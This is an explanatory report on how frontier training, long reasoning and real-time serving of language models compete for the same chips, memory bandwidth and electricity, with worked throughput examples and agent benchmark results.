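# How frontier training, reasoning models and low-latency inference compete for the same chips and electricity

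## What do training, reasoning and real-time serving share?

An AI accelerator is a chip designed for the arithmetic of neural networks, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. The best-known kinds are Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind use accelerators to train new models, to run models that reason at length over hard problems, and to answer people who are waiting for a reply. All three uses draw on the same supply of accelerators and electricity. By late 2025 the five largest chip designers had shipped roughly 20 million accelerators, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Leaders at most major AI companies still say they want more compute (computing power) than they can buy.

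A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of one. Its weights, the billions or trillions of numbers it learns in training, determine which token is likely to come next. An accelerator chip has to read those weights repeatedly, so it has high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is fast memory in the same package as the processor. HBM is the chip's most expensive component.

Training sets a model's weights. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token across a very large body of text, and the training software corrects the weights slightly after each batch of predictions. Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model attempts tasks such as programming problems, a checker grades the attempts, and the software adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-graded ones more likely. Inference is running a trained model to produce output, and serving is inference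 for users or customers. A reasoning model is trained, largely through reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. An agent is a running session of a model that works through a task in many steps and uses tools, for instance to search files or run code.

### What each use needs

Training a frontier model can occupy tens of thousands of accelerators for weeks or months, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* Each accelerator handles part of the data or part of the model, and they exchange results at every step, so one slow chip can hold up the rest. No user is waiting for a response, so a run can pause and resume from a saved copy, though this delays the finish.

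Long reasoning needs many tokens per task. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) used 21,024 posted prices for AI models and found that the price of inference at constant quality fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half. The price of a completed task stopped falling over the period Zhu could measure, because reasoning models raised token use faster than token prices fell. Prices are an indirect guide to hardware use, since sellers can change their margins. The growth in tokens is more direct evidence, because each additional token requires more computation.

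Real-time serving requires low-latency inference, which means that a reply starts soon after the user's request and its tokens arrive fast. Faster replies cost more to serve, and *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) models how the cost of a token changes with the speed at which a system writes tokens one after another. Lennart Heim, an AI policy researcher, told Scientific American that inference spikes when everyone is awake, while training is continuous. A developer with enough chips for the afternoon peak therefore has some to spare at night.

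The categories overlap a good deal. A programmer watching a coding agent wants both long reasoning and fast tokens. Reinforcement learning involves a lot of inference, because the model must generate its attempts before they can be graded. Researchers use coding agents too. Epoch AI's *AI adoption and use* reported in October 2026 that spending on these agents by OpenAI's researchers was doubling roughly every month.

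For this reason, Heim prefers to divide compute by purpose, into research and development and serving. Research compute covers experiments and data generation as well as training runs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) cites an estimate that experiments, rather than final training runs, used most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024.

### Counting a mixed stock

Developers use several makes and generations of chip, so dividing a pool of chips into shares requires a common unit. The usual one is the H100-equivalent, named after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) divides the peak number of dense 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the same figure for the H100, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as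 an H100, so a fleet of one million TPUv7s and one million H100s counts as about 3.3 million H100-equivalents.

"8-bit" refers to how coarsely the chip stores each number. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses that format because developers now use it widely for inference and the major laboratories also use it for training. Its documentation calls the unit an "imperfect proxy" because it is based on paper specifications. A chip reaches its peak only if nothing else slows it down, and during inference it often has to wait for memory or for the links between chips.

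In November 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as compute. Li applied it to chip sales in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* and found that the capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold, while the same hardware's 8-bit compute had grown 2.6-fold. Although H100-equivalents are a reasonable measure of the pool's size, they give a poor estimate of how many agents it can run.

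### The allocation identity

At any moment an accelerator is working on research, working on serving, or idle. Let *r*, *s* and *i* stand for the shares of the pool in each state, weighted by H100-equivalents. Then

*r* + *s* + *i* = 1.

The equation counts tokens from long reasoning under *s* when a customer requested them and under *r* when they were generated for a training run or a researcher. The idle share includes chips that a developer keeps free for peak demand, chips between jobs and chips under repair. The equation is true by definition, both for one company's pool of chips and for the world's.

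The competition matters because the stock of chips grows slowly compared with how fast demand can change. Suppose a developer has one million H100-equivalents, with 500,000 used for research, 400,000 for serving and 100,000 held in reserve. If serving suddenly requires a quarter more chips, the reserve covers the increase exactly. If serving requires twice as many and no new chips arrive, the developer uses up the reserve and has only 200,000 left for research, a cut of 60 per cent.

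Growth in the supply of chips only partly offsets a sudden rise in serving. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, which works out to growth of about a tenth in an average month. At that rate, the developer in the example would gain some 100,000 H100-equivalents in the month that serving doubled, and research would still lose 200,000. Over a full year both uses can expand, though research gets less than it otherwise could have. The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute* reports that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, has described such choices, about which projects to shelve for lack of compute.

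The delays come one after another along the supply chain:

- **Design.** Designing a cutting-edge AI chip takes a year or longer, according to IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made*, a guide from a policy think tank.
- **Factories.** A new advanced chip plant takes two to four years or more, by the account in Huxiu's *AI芯片荒蔓延，或成中美科技角力最大变量* (2026), an article on the chip shortage from a Chinese business site.
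- **Installation.** Finished chips then wait for a place in a data centre. About 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI reckons that roughly 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter, or 12 million if it takes two.

Chipmakers and developers are cautious about expanding because they can't forecast demand well, and this adds to the delay. A chipmaker that builds a plant without customers risks ruin, Heim says, and a developer that orders too many data centres spends huge sums on unused capacity.

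A single developer can get more capacity sooner by renting it from another company. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre of about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which is now part of SpaceX. The deal gave Anthropic more chips without any new factory, but xAI gave up the use of them and the world's total supply stayed the same. Better software also helps by getting more work from each chip, but whoever runs the chips must still decide whether training, reasoning or real-time serving gets the extra capacity.

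### The layers underneath

Training, reasoning and real-time serving share at least six inputs: processor chips, memory, packaging, data centres, electricity and money. The first three make up the accelerator. TSMC fabricates nearly all of the world's leading AI processor chips, mainly in Taiwan, while SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the high-bandwidth memory. TSMC then packages the processors and memory together. Epoch AI estimates that parts for the chips of four major designers cost about $53 billion in 2025, excluding the surrounding networking, cooling, power delivery, buildings and land.

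Those surroundings are the data-centre layer, which brings in the electricity. One accelerator at full load draws around 1,000 watts, about as much as a microwave oven. According to Epoch AI, a whole site typically draws roughly twice as much power as its chips, so a million such chips need about one gigawatt and their site needs about two. Data-centre operators often quote IT power, which falls between these two figures because it includes servers and network equipment but excludes cooling and other building loads.

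Supply grows only as fast as its slowest-growing input, which changes over time. Huxiu identifies data-centre power as the tightest limit in 2024 and 2025, and chip production from 2026. Epoch AI judged that high-bandwidth memory was perhaps the most binding constraint on making AI chips in late 2025. These are analysts' judgements, and they may differ on when one shortage overtook another.

Two uses may compete at one layer and not at another. Overnight training and daytime serving can share the same accelerators without conflict, but a developer that wants to expand both during the day has to buy more chips. A training site in one region and a serving site in another draw on different power stations, but their memory came from the same three manufacturers. Phone makers compete with AI developers for processor chips and memory, but not for data-centre space. TSMC makes both smartphone and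 AI chips, and AI demand has filled so much of its advanced production capacity that even Apple has run short, according to Huxiu. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026), an analysis for the think tank CSIS, traces memory shortages across several industries to AI's demand for HBM.

Money differs from the other shared layers because research and serving help fund each other even as they compete for the same budget. Chips and computing time already take 54 to 62 per cent of spending at the leading AI companies with published breakdowns. Serving brings in the revenue that pays for research, and research produces the models that customers will pay for later. A developer that leaves serving short of computing time to speed up a training run may find it harder to finance the next one.

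### Deployed intelligence and centralised control

Deployed intelligence, or how much AI a pool can run at once, is a different quantity from the size of the pool. It covers how many model instances are running, how fast they run and how capable they are. There is no agreed way to combine these into one number, and capability is the hardest to include. Epoch AI combines many benchmark scores into a single index, but it describes a value on that index, taken alone, as "an abstract number". A model with twice the score is not twice as useful, and there is no standard way to calculate how many weak models equal a strong one.

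Even the number of instances depends heavily on which model is running and how it is run. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that the hardware produced over the next two years could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents on the most capable current models, or billions on cheaper ones. Epoch AI's earlier *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimated the equivalent number of human workers, on tasks that AI could already do, at about 7 million, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Giving number, speed and capability separately seems more honest than multiplying them together.

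Centralised control means that one company, alliance or government decides what a large part of the shared pool is used for. This has no standard measure either, because owning a chip, renting it and deciding what runs on it are different things. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks ownership, but most frontier developers do not own the chips they use. Counting chips by who uses them also leaves gaps. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own cloud for its own customers, and OpenAI shares in the revenue but does not operationally control the machines. Epoch AI roughly estimates that including those machines might raise OpenAI's total by about a quarter.

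Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana shows why it is hard to say who controls AI compute. At the end of 2025 it held Trainium chips equivalent to about 500,000 H100s for Anthropic's use. Amazon operates the campus, Anthropic chooses the workload, and the United States government has jurisdiction over both companies and the land. Control already looks concentrated when judged by location, since 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. But many firms make the day-to-day decisions about what to run, and the five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025.

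## Why do the three uses load the same chip differently?

An H100-equivalent measures how fast a chip can multiply, but the chip also has to fetch the numbers it multiplies from its HBM, and the rate at which it can do so is its memory bandwidth. Pretraining and reading prompts are limited mostly by arithmetic speed, while writing answers is limited mostly by memory bandwidth. A developer can therefore run short of bandwidth while much of its arithmetic capacity sits idle.

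### Arithmetic and data movement

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) models inference with a single rule:

step time = max(arithmetic time, data-movement time).

The rule takes the longer of the two times, not their sum, because a chip can compute and read from memory at once. While it computes one layer of a model, it can already load the weights for the next.

Whether a chip spends longer reading weights from memory or doing arithmetic depends mainly on how many tokens share each reading of the weights. Fetching a weight takes the same time whether the chip then applies it to one token or to ten thousand, but the time for arithmetic grows with every token. The processors therefore wait for weights when there are few tokens and become the bottleneck when there are many.

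Inference has two stages, which sit near opposite ends of this range. In prefill, the model processes the whole input in parallel. For an 8,000-token prompt, the chip does 8,000 tokens' worth of arithmetic for one reading of the weights, so arithmetic usually limits speed. Prefill also fills the KV cache. For each token, the model computes keys and values, which are sets of numbers it uses to work out how earlier text bears on later tokens. Keeping these numbers in HBM means the model doesn't have to process the entire text again for every new token.

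In decode, the model writes its output one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before. For each new token, the chips must reread the weights and the KV cache for all the text so far, but they do only one token's worth of arithmetic per user, so memory bandwidth usually limits the speed. Operators reduce the weight reads per token by serving many users in one batch, so that reading the weights once produces a token for each user. Batching doesn't reduce the KV cache reads per token, because each user has a different cache.

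Pretraining looks much more like prefill. The text already exists, so the chips can process many tokens in parallel instead of waiting for the model to generate them one by one. Each forward pass is followed by a backward pass, which computes how to correct the weights and takes roughly twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass.

### A worked example

Epoch AI applies its rule to Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, running on a GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Nvidia GPUs. Each user sends 8,000 tokens and gets 1,000 back. At its peak the rack performs 720 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second and reads 576 terabytes per second from HBM. The model has a trillion weights but uses only 32 billion for each token. It uses so few because most of the network, according to Nvidia's description, consists of 384 "experts" per layer, of which the model selects eight for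 each token.

Each token requires one multiplication and one addition per active weight, or 64 billion operations in total. The rack takes about 0.7 milliseconds (ms) to do this for each user's 8,000 tokens. Relating the tokens to one another adds roughly 0.35 ms, assuming 8-bit arithmetic runs at half the 4-bit speed. For a batch of *B* users, prefill arithmetic therefore takes about *B* ms.

Moving the data for prefill takes far less time. At four bits each, the weights take up 500 gigabytes, which the rack reads in 0.87 ms. It then writes about 280 megabytes of KV cache per user, which adds almost no time.

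In decode, the rack has to read those 500 gigabytes once for each of the 1,000 output tokens, which takes 868 ms however many users there are. Rereading the KV caches adds about 0.5 ms per user. These are the totals:

| Stage | Arithmetic (ms) | Data movement (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill, 8,000 tokens | 1*B* | 0.9 + 0.0005*B* |
| Decode, 1,000 tokens | 0.5*B* | 868 + 0.5*B* |
| Both stages | 1.5*B* | 869 + 0.5*B* |

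Setting 1.5*B* equal to 869 + 0.5*B* gives *B* = 869. With fewer users than that, data movement takes longer. With more, arithmetic does.

The table's entry for decode arithmetic is doubtful. Epoch AI first derives it as 0.3*B* ms but then uses 0.5*B* in its totals. Recomputing it from the model's 61 layers and 64 attention heads gives about 0.28*B*, so the lower figure looks right. The lower figure also fits Epoch AI's finding that data movement dominates decode at every batch size. With 0.3*B*, total arithmetic falls to 1.3*B* ms and the crossover rises to about 1,090 users.

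The correction doesn't change the overall pattern. By Epoch AI's totals, 100 users together receive about 109,000 output tokens per second, and 869 users receive about 667,000. Up to the crossover, extra users slow the rack only a little, because they share weight reads that it has to make anyway. Beyond the crossover, total output stays flat and each extra user slows down everyone else.

### Using the idle half

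The table adds the two stages together, which assumes that they can overlap. If the rack ran them one after the other for 869 users, its memory would be nearly idle during prefill, as would much of its arithmetic capacity during decode, and the batch would take about 2.2 seconds. With chunked prefill, the software cuts incoming prompts into pieces and processes a piece alongside each decode step, so new users' prefill uses the arithmetic capacity that existing users' decode leaves free. The same batch then takes about 1.3 seconds. In practice the overlap is imperfect, because each user's attention calculation needs a separate KV cache and is harder to combine with other users' calculations than the rest of the work is. Epoch AI finds that this matters little at 8,000 tokens and more at longer contexts.

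Speculative decoding reduces how often the chip has to read the large model's weights. A small draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass. Each correct guess saves one full reading of the weights. Epoch AI estimates that good implementations triple decode throughput at a given batch size but increase total throughput 1.6 to 2 times, because prefill doesn't get faster.

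The technique uses spare arithmetic capacity to save bandwidth, so it raises throughput only while bandwidth is the limit. If each pass yields three tokens, the data-movement time in the example falls to about 290 + 0.17*B* ms, and the crossover drops from 869 users to roughly 220. Counting the arithmetic the large model does on wrong guesses would lower the crossover a little further.

### From the formula to measured speeds

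Real racks fall well short of these peaks. Epoch AI estimated the shortfall by comparing its predictions with 111 benchmark runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to share K2.6's core design. The runs came from InferenceX, a public set of inference benchmarks run by SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm. Epoch AI adjusted three numbers to best match the measured waits for the first token and for each token after it. In the best fit, chips reached 65 per cent of their peak arithmetic and 30 per cent of their peak bandwidth, plus a fixed delay of 5 ms per token. The bandwidth figure is low partly because it also reflects the time chips spend sending data to one another, which the formula leaves out.

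With these corrections, Epoch AI's estimate for one rack falls to 400,000 output tokens per second. Epoch AI gives the uncorrected figure as 610,000 in one passage and 640,000 in another, and both include refinements that the table omits. The corrected figure is roughly consistent with the table, since 65 per cent of the table's 667,000 is about 433,000 before accounting for any fixed delay.

The estimate is still an extrapolation, because even the largest Kimi runs used far fewer chips than a full rack. The uncorrected formula also overestimated speed fivefold on average across the benchmark runs, though by less in the high-throughput ones.

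The corrections also raise the crossover, because bandwidth falls further below its peak than arithmetic does and memory therefore remains the limit up to a higher number of users. Applying the two efficiencies to the table's totals puts the crossover at about 4,500 users, or about 550 with speculative decoding. The figure of 869 applies to an ideal rack, and an operator would have to measure the real one.

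### Long reasoning and agents

A reasoning model writes its long chain of steps during decode. Suppose each user of the same ideal rack sends 1,000 tokens and the model writes 10,000. By Epoch AI's formulas, a batch of *B* users needs about 2.3*B* ms for arithmetic and about 8,700 + 3.7*B* ms for data movement. Each extra user adds more time for data movement than for arithmetic, so bandwidth is the limit at any batch size.

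A long new input has the opposite effect. Prefill compares each token with all the tokens before it, so this part of the arithmetic grows with the square of the input's length. Epoch AI estimates that the crossover falls from 869 users with 8,000-token inputs to about 130 with 25,000-token inputs, while the simplified formulas give roughly 180 for the longer input. On either estimate, a fairly small batch of long, unfamiliar documents can use all the rack's arithmetic capacity.

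Agents also have very long inputs, but little of the text in each request is new. After an agent opens a file or runs a test, it sends the model its entire history again, with the latest result at the end. If the KV cache for that history is still in memory, the system only needs to run prefill on the new part. Epoch AI's example treats each request as a single turn, so it doesn't include this reuse.

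In one benchmark of coding agents, the system can reuse nearly all of the input. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), in *AgentX*, built the benchmark for SemiAnalysis from 393 recorded coding sessions by the firm's staff. The median request had 142,000 tokens of input and only 444 of output. The developers of vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models, analysed the same benchmark and report a median of 43 turns per session and a cache hit rate, the share of input that the system can reuse, above 96 per cent (vLLM, 2026).

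*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) found nearly the same pattern in a separate set of about 4,300 sessions that 43 developers ran with Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI. In the median step, the model reused 119,000 tokens, read 875 new ones and wrote 214. The overall hit rate was 95.7 per cent. The whole collection had about 290 input tokens for every output token, compared with eight in Epoch AI's example. Neither group of users is typical, since one consists largely of self-described power users and the other of researchers who build such systems, but the close match makes it unlikely that either result is a fluke of its sample.

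Reuse removes most of the prefill arithmetic but leaves a heavy load on memory. Kimi K2.6 needs about 35 kilobytes of KV cache per token, so a session of 142,000 tokens takes up about 5 gigabytes, and the rack reads all of it for every token it generates in that session. With 100 such sessions in a batch, the rack reads as much KV cache as weights at each step. With prompts of 8,000 tokens, the two amounts are equal at about 1,800 users.

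Memory capacity also runs short. Once the weights are loaded, the rack has about 12.9 terabytes of HBM left, enough for the caches of roughly 46,000 prompts of 8,000 tokens but only about 2,600 of these agent sessions. Each session needs its cache space even between turns, when the agent is usually waiting for a tool. The median gap between turns in the AgentX recordings was 3.84 seconds.

In the benchmark, Quilici and colleagues ran DeepSeek V4 Pro, a large open-weight Chinese model, on two of Nvidia's chips, the B200 and the B300, which has 50 per cent more HBM. The B300 system had room for about 43 million tokens of KV cache, compared with about 22 million for the B200 system. Cache space nearly doubled with only 50 per cent more memory, presumably because the weights took up the same space on both. With 384 agents running at once, the B300 system had 91 per cent of the input cached in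 HBM. With 196 agents, the B200 system had 73 per cent cached there and nearly another 20 per cent in the server's ordinary memory, which is larger but slower.

Fetching a cache from ordinary memory is still much faster than rebuilding it. In one test that Quilici and colleagues cite, reloading 32,000 tokens took 0.32 seconds and recomputing them took about 2.5 seconds. Reloading works only if the system still has the cache. Operators delete caches that go unused for long, and people often pause longer than that to read, think or type. After such a miss, the system has to rebuild the cache, which turns a memory-heavy request back into an arithmetic-heavy one. In the sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected, systems prefilled 3.8 times as many tokens because of these misses as they did for new input.

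Agents also launch subagents, which are helpers with their own tasks. About 44 per cent of the AgentX sessions launched at least one, and those sessions had a median of four. Subagents that start with a fresh context cause bursts of prefill with little cached work to reuse, and several may start at once.

Such a burst can delay everyone else using the same chips. By default, vLLM processes prompts in order of arrival, so one long prompt can take every available slot while dozens of short turns wait behind it. vLLM's developers capped each prompt at 512 tokens per step. In their tests with DeepSeek V4 Pro, the cap increased the tokens processed per GPU by up to 93 per cent, and the speed that nine in ten requests achieved rose by a factor of about 2.3. However, answers to the long prompts took longer to begin.

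A change to SGLang, a similar program, shows the conflict between the stages even more clearly. Its developers forced rounds of decode between prefills, which raised output by 141 per cent but lengthened the median wait for a first token from 36.5 to 59 seconds. Operators can also put prefill and decode on separate groups of chips, or on chips designed for one stage, but must then keep the two groups' speeds in balance as traffic changes.

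Some newer models need less memory. Kimi K3, the much larger successor to K2.6, replaces most of its attention layers with ones that keep a fixed-size summary, so the memory those layers need doesn't grow with the length of the text, as *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) explains. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) counts 24 of 93 layers that still keep a growing cache, which takes 22.9 gibibytes per million tokens at 16-bit precision. At the 8-bit precision of Epoch AI's example, the cache would be about a third the size of K2.6's. The balance between arithmetic, bandwidth and memory space therefore depends on the model's design as well as the job. It also depends on the type of agent, as *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) points out, because one that operates a computer and one that only chats can load the hardware in quite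 different proportions.

### What training needs

Reinforcement learning is less arithmetic-heavy than other training because the model generates its attempts at each task by decode. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) reports that, when each update waits for all the attempts to finish, generating them takes 49 per cent of an average step on ordinary tasks and 58 per cent on tasks with long reasoning. Other measurements in the survey range from about 70 per cent to more than 90. *SortedRL* (2026) identifies HBM bandwidth as the main limit on generation speed, as it is in serving.

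A serving system, however, can send each answer as soon as it is ready, while in this kind of training a few very long attempts hold up the entire update. As the shorter attempts finish, the batch shrinks and the chips read all the weights to produce only a few tokens. Speculative decoding is particularly useful then, according to *Taming the Long-Tail* (2025), because the chips have so much spare arithmetic capacity. Developers can also start the next round before the longest attempts finish, though the model then learns partly from attempts by an older version of itself.

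Pretraining especially needs fast links between chips, because the chips must exchange results at every step to keep the weights the same in all copies of the model. *Agora* (2026) describes the process as a series of barriers that no chip can pass until every chip has arrived. Breakdowns are routine with tens of thousands of chips. Meta's training run for Llama 3 405B had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours.

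Slow network links can hold back training as much as slow chips do. In an experiment in *TRANSIT* (2026), cutting the network speed of one machine out of 16 from 400 to 100 gigabits per second halved the whole job's throughput. Adding machines doesn't necessarily help. A developer may need more GPUs just to hold a large model and its training data structures, but dividing the model more finely leaves each GPU with less arithmetic to do and more messages to exchange. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026), an account of training the Swiss model Apertus on up to 4,096 GPUs, found that communication limited large runs more than peak arithmetic did. Arithmetic therefore limits training only where the network can keep up.

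Distance makes this harder, because a cluster of more than 100,000 GPUs often needs several buildings. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes the network Meta built to connect them. Messages between racks in the same zone take 7 times as long to arrive as messages within a rack, messages between zones take 15 times as long, and messages between buildings take 30 times as long. Meta hides much of the delay by sending data while the chips are still calculating and by keeping the most frequent exchanges between nearby chips.

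Serving a large model also needs fast links, but over a much smaller group of chips. A rack like the one in Epoch AI's example can hold a complete copy of the model and answer its users without waiting for any other rack. Si and colleagues note that the chips in such a group typically exchange only a few megabytes at a time, so preparing a message can take longer than sending it. Cutting the delay before each message therefore matters more for these exchanges than adding network capacity. If a rack fails, its users lose their sessions or wait for another rack to rebuild their caches, but the other racks keep running.

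## What does a faster reply cost in total output?

When a rack serves a smaller batch, each user gets tokens faster, but the rack produces fewer tokens in total because fewer users share each read of the model's weights.

### Shrinking the batch

In Epoch AI's rack example, up to the crossover at 869 users, a batch of *B* users gets 1,000 output tokens each in

cycle time = 868 + 0.5*B* ms.

Each cycle spends a fixed 868 ms reading weights and the rest reading KV caches. With 869 users, the cycle lasts about 1,300 ms, so each user gets 768 tokens per second and the rack produces 667,000 per second in total. With 87 users, the cycle lasts about 910 ms. Each user then gets about 1,100 tokens per second, 1.4 times as many, but the rack's output falls sevenfold to about 95,000 per second.

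Cutting the batch further would gain little, because the 868 ms remains. A very small batch can leave some of Kimi K2.6's experts unread, which shortens the cycle somewhat, but if tokens chose experts at random, 87 users would still need about 84 per cent of the experts at each step.

Commercial services are far slower than this. In spot checks in spring 2026, Epoch AI found about 30 to 35 tokens per second for GPT-5.5, 40 to 45 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 50 to 60 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. One reason is that the formula leaves out communication between chips and the fixed delay at every step. Correcting it with the efficiencies and the 5 ms delay per token that Epoch AI fitted to benchmark runs gives the right-hand half of this table:

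| Users | Ideal speed per user (tokens/s) | Ideal rack output (tokens/s) | Corrected speed per user (tokens/s) | Corrected rack output (tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 87 | 1,097 | 95,000 | 124 | 11,000 |
| 869 | 768 | 667,000 | 107 | 93,000 |
| 4,500 | 148 | 667,000 | 65 | 292,000 |

The fixed delay means users gain even less from small batches. It adds five seconds per 1,000 tokens whatever the batch size, so going from 869 users to 87 now raises each user's speed by only 16 per cent and cuts total output more than eightfold. An operator who lets each user's speed fall from 107 to 65 tokens per second triples the rack's output. The corrected figures exclude speculative decoding, which would raise the speeds.

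### Spreading the model over more chips

An operator can also speed up replies by dividing the weights among more chips, so that each chip has less to read. To work out how far this can go, Erdil splits the time for each token into arithmetic, memory reads, network transfers and fixed delays. His model then searches over batch sizes and ways of dividing the work, and keeps the setups that no other setup beats on both speed and cost.

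A simplified version of the model shows why speed has a limit. If *N* chips share the weights,

time per token = *R*/*N* + 2*d*(√*N* − 1).

*R* is the time one chip would need to read all the weights. The second term is the time chips spend waiting for messages from each other. It grows with the square root of *N* because the best arrangement is a grid, in which each chip exchanges results only with the chips in its own row or column. The constant *d* is the number of exchanges per token multiplied by the delay of one message.

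One H100 would need about 42 ms to read the 70 billion weights of Meta's Llama 3 70B at 16-bit precision. The model has 80 layers with four exchanges each, and a message takes about a microsecond, so *d* is 0.32 ms. The fastest setup uses 26 chips, which take 1.6 ms to read the weights and 2.6 ms to exchange messages, and it produces 234 tokens per second. With 100 chips, reading takes 0.4 ms but messages take 5.8 ms, so the speed drops to about 160 tokens per second.

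Two rules of thumb follow from the simplified model. The top speed of a dense model, one that uses all its weights for every token, falls roughly with the square root of its size and rises only with the cube root of memory bandwidth. Google's measurements of its PaLM models fit the first rule well: the best times per token were 4, 13 and 32 ms for 8, 62 and 540 billion weights. Groq's inference chips have about 24 times the H100's memory bandwidth, so the second rule implies a top speed about 2.9 times as high. In the data Erdil used, Groq's service was two to three times as fast as the fastest one on Nvidia chips.

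The full model also accounts for limited network capacity and delays in Nvidia's communication software. With speculative decoding, it predicts a maximum of 122 tokens per second for a single user of Llama 3.1 405B on 48 H100s, and 215 for DeepSeek-V3 on 14. These limits apply only to those models on H100s. vLLM's developers have since measured up to 376 tokens per second with MiniMax M3, a newer Chinese model.

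Without the fixed delays, eight times as many chips could generate tokens four times as fast, so quadrupling the speed would only double the cost of each token. The delays make the cost per token rise more and more steeply as speed nears its ceiling.

Erdil also estimates where on the curve sellers choose to operate. He assumes that a token's value to customers rises as a power of its speed, and finds that an exponent of about 3 best fits the prices and speeds offered in 2024. A seller would then choose the speed at which going 1 per cent faster adds about 3 per cent to the cost of a token. The fit is rough, and one of the paper's main tables uses an exponent of 4 instead. With that exponent, the best choice for DeepSeek-V3 is 116 tokens per second, little more than half its maximum speed, at $1.10 per million tokens.

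Speculative decoding is the main exception to the trade-off. If the large model accepts 80 per cent of the draft model's guesses, Erdil's preferred setup for Llama 3.1 405B goes from 35 tokens per second at $6.54 per million tokens to 71 at $7.33. Once an operator has adopted it, any further increase in speed again reduces total output.

### How many agents a chip can serve at each speed

Erdil's calculations concern single replies, mostly to short prompts. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models and hardware, built a benchmark called AgentPerf to measure the trade-off for coding agents. The firm's *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes the original version, which replays recorded sessions of agents fixing issues in public code repositories. Each session has up to 200 turns, and the average request has about 27,000 input tokens. Operators may use their production methods,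 including KV cache reuse and speculative decoding. The test sessions stay private so that vendors can't tune their systems to them.

The software doubles the number of simultaneous agents until the system misses a speed target, then searches for the highest number that passes. Three quarters of requests must reach the target speed, and 95 per cent must receive a first token within the time limit. For DeepSeek V4 Pro the launch tiers were:

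| Tier | Minimum speed (tokens/s) | Longest wait for first token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10 seconds |
| 2 | 60 | 5 seconds |
| 3 | 180 | 3 seconds |

Nvidia reports that its GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs, served 61,400 agents per megawatt and 57.5 per GPU, compared with 2,600 and 1.4 for the older H200. By those counts, the newer system served about 24 times as many agents per megawatt and 41 times as many per GPU, although Nvidia's headline figure is "up to 20x".

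The comparison probably overstates the GB300's advantage. Nvidia tuned that system itself, whereas Artificial Analysis configured the H200 and warned that it might have more room for improvement. The per-megawatt figures also count only the power used by the GPUs and their memory. A whole site draws roughly twice as much power as its chips, so the GB300 supports about 30,000 agents per megawatt of site power.

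There is some doubt about which speed the counts refer to. Nvidia's technical post labels them as results for 30 tokens per second and lists tiers of 30, 100 and 300, while another Nvidia post refers to 20 and 60, as does Artificial Analysis. *NVIDIA AgentPerf and the Battle to Define the Agent Infrastructure Benchmark*, a trade-press article (Callahan, 2026), gives 91,507 agents per megawatt for the GB300 at 20 tokens per second. The two GB300 figures are compatible if Nvidia's is for 30, because multiplying agents by speed then gives about 1.8 million tokens per second per megawatt in both cases. This would be expected of a system already at full throughput, where a 50 per cent increase in speed would reduce the number of agents by a third.

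Nvidia's posts give no agent counts for the faster tiers. The closest substitute comes from AgentX, the SemiAnalysis benchmark of coding agents, which uses different sessions with much longer inputs. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 1.6T* interpolates between measured results for the GB300:

| Speed per user (tokens/s) | Throughput per chip (tokens/s) | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 103 | 82,770 | $0.008 |
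| 168 | 21,937 | $0.029 |
| 234 | 6,029 | $0.11 |

The throughput counts every token the system handles, including the cached input that makes up most of an agent's requests, so the costs look very low. Raising each user's speed by a factor of 2.3, from 103 to 234 tokens per second, cuts throughput by a factor of 14. Throughput therefore falls roughly with the cube of speed, which is close to the exponent Erdil inferred from market prices for different models on older chips. The number of agents per chip falls even further, because each agent also uses tokens faster.

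Total output depends as much on the model as on the reply speed. In the AgentX runs that vLLM's developers highlight, 12 GB300s served 256 agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro at 58 tokens per second, or about 21 agents per chip. At a similar speed, 16 GB300s served 48 agents on Kimi K3, or three per chip. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, compared with 1.6 trillion for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

A count at only one speed can therefore mislead a buyer, and Artificial Analysis has since dropped the fixed tiers. According to its *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*, the benchmark now plots each system's total throughput against speed, per megawatt, per chip and per dollar of rental cost.

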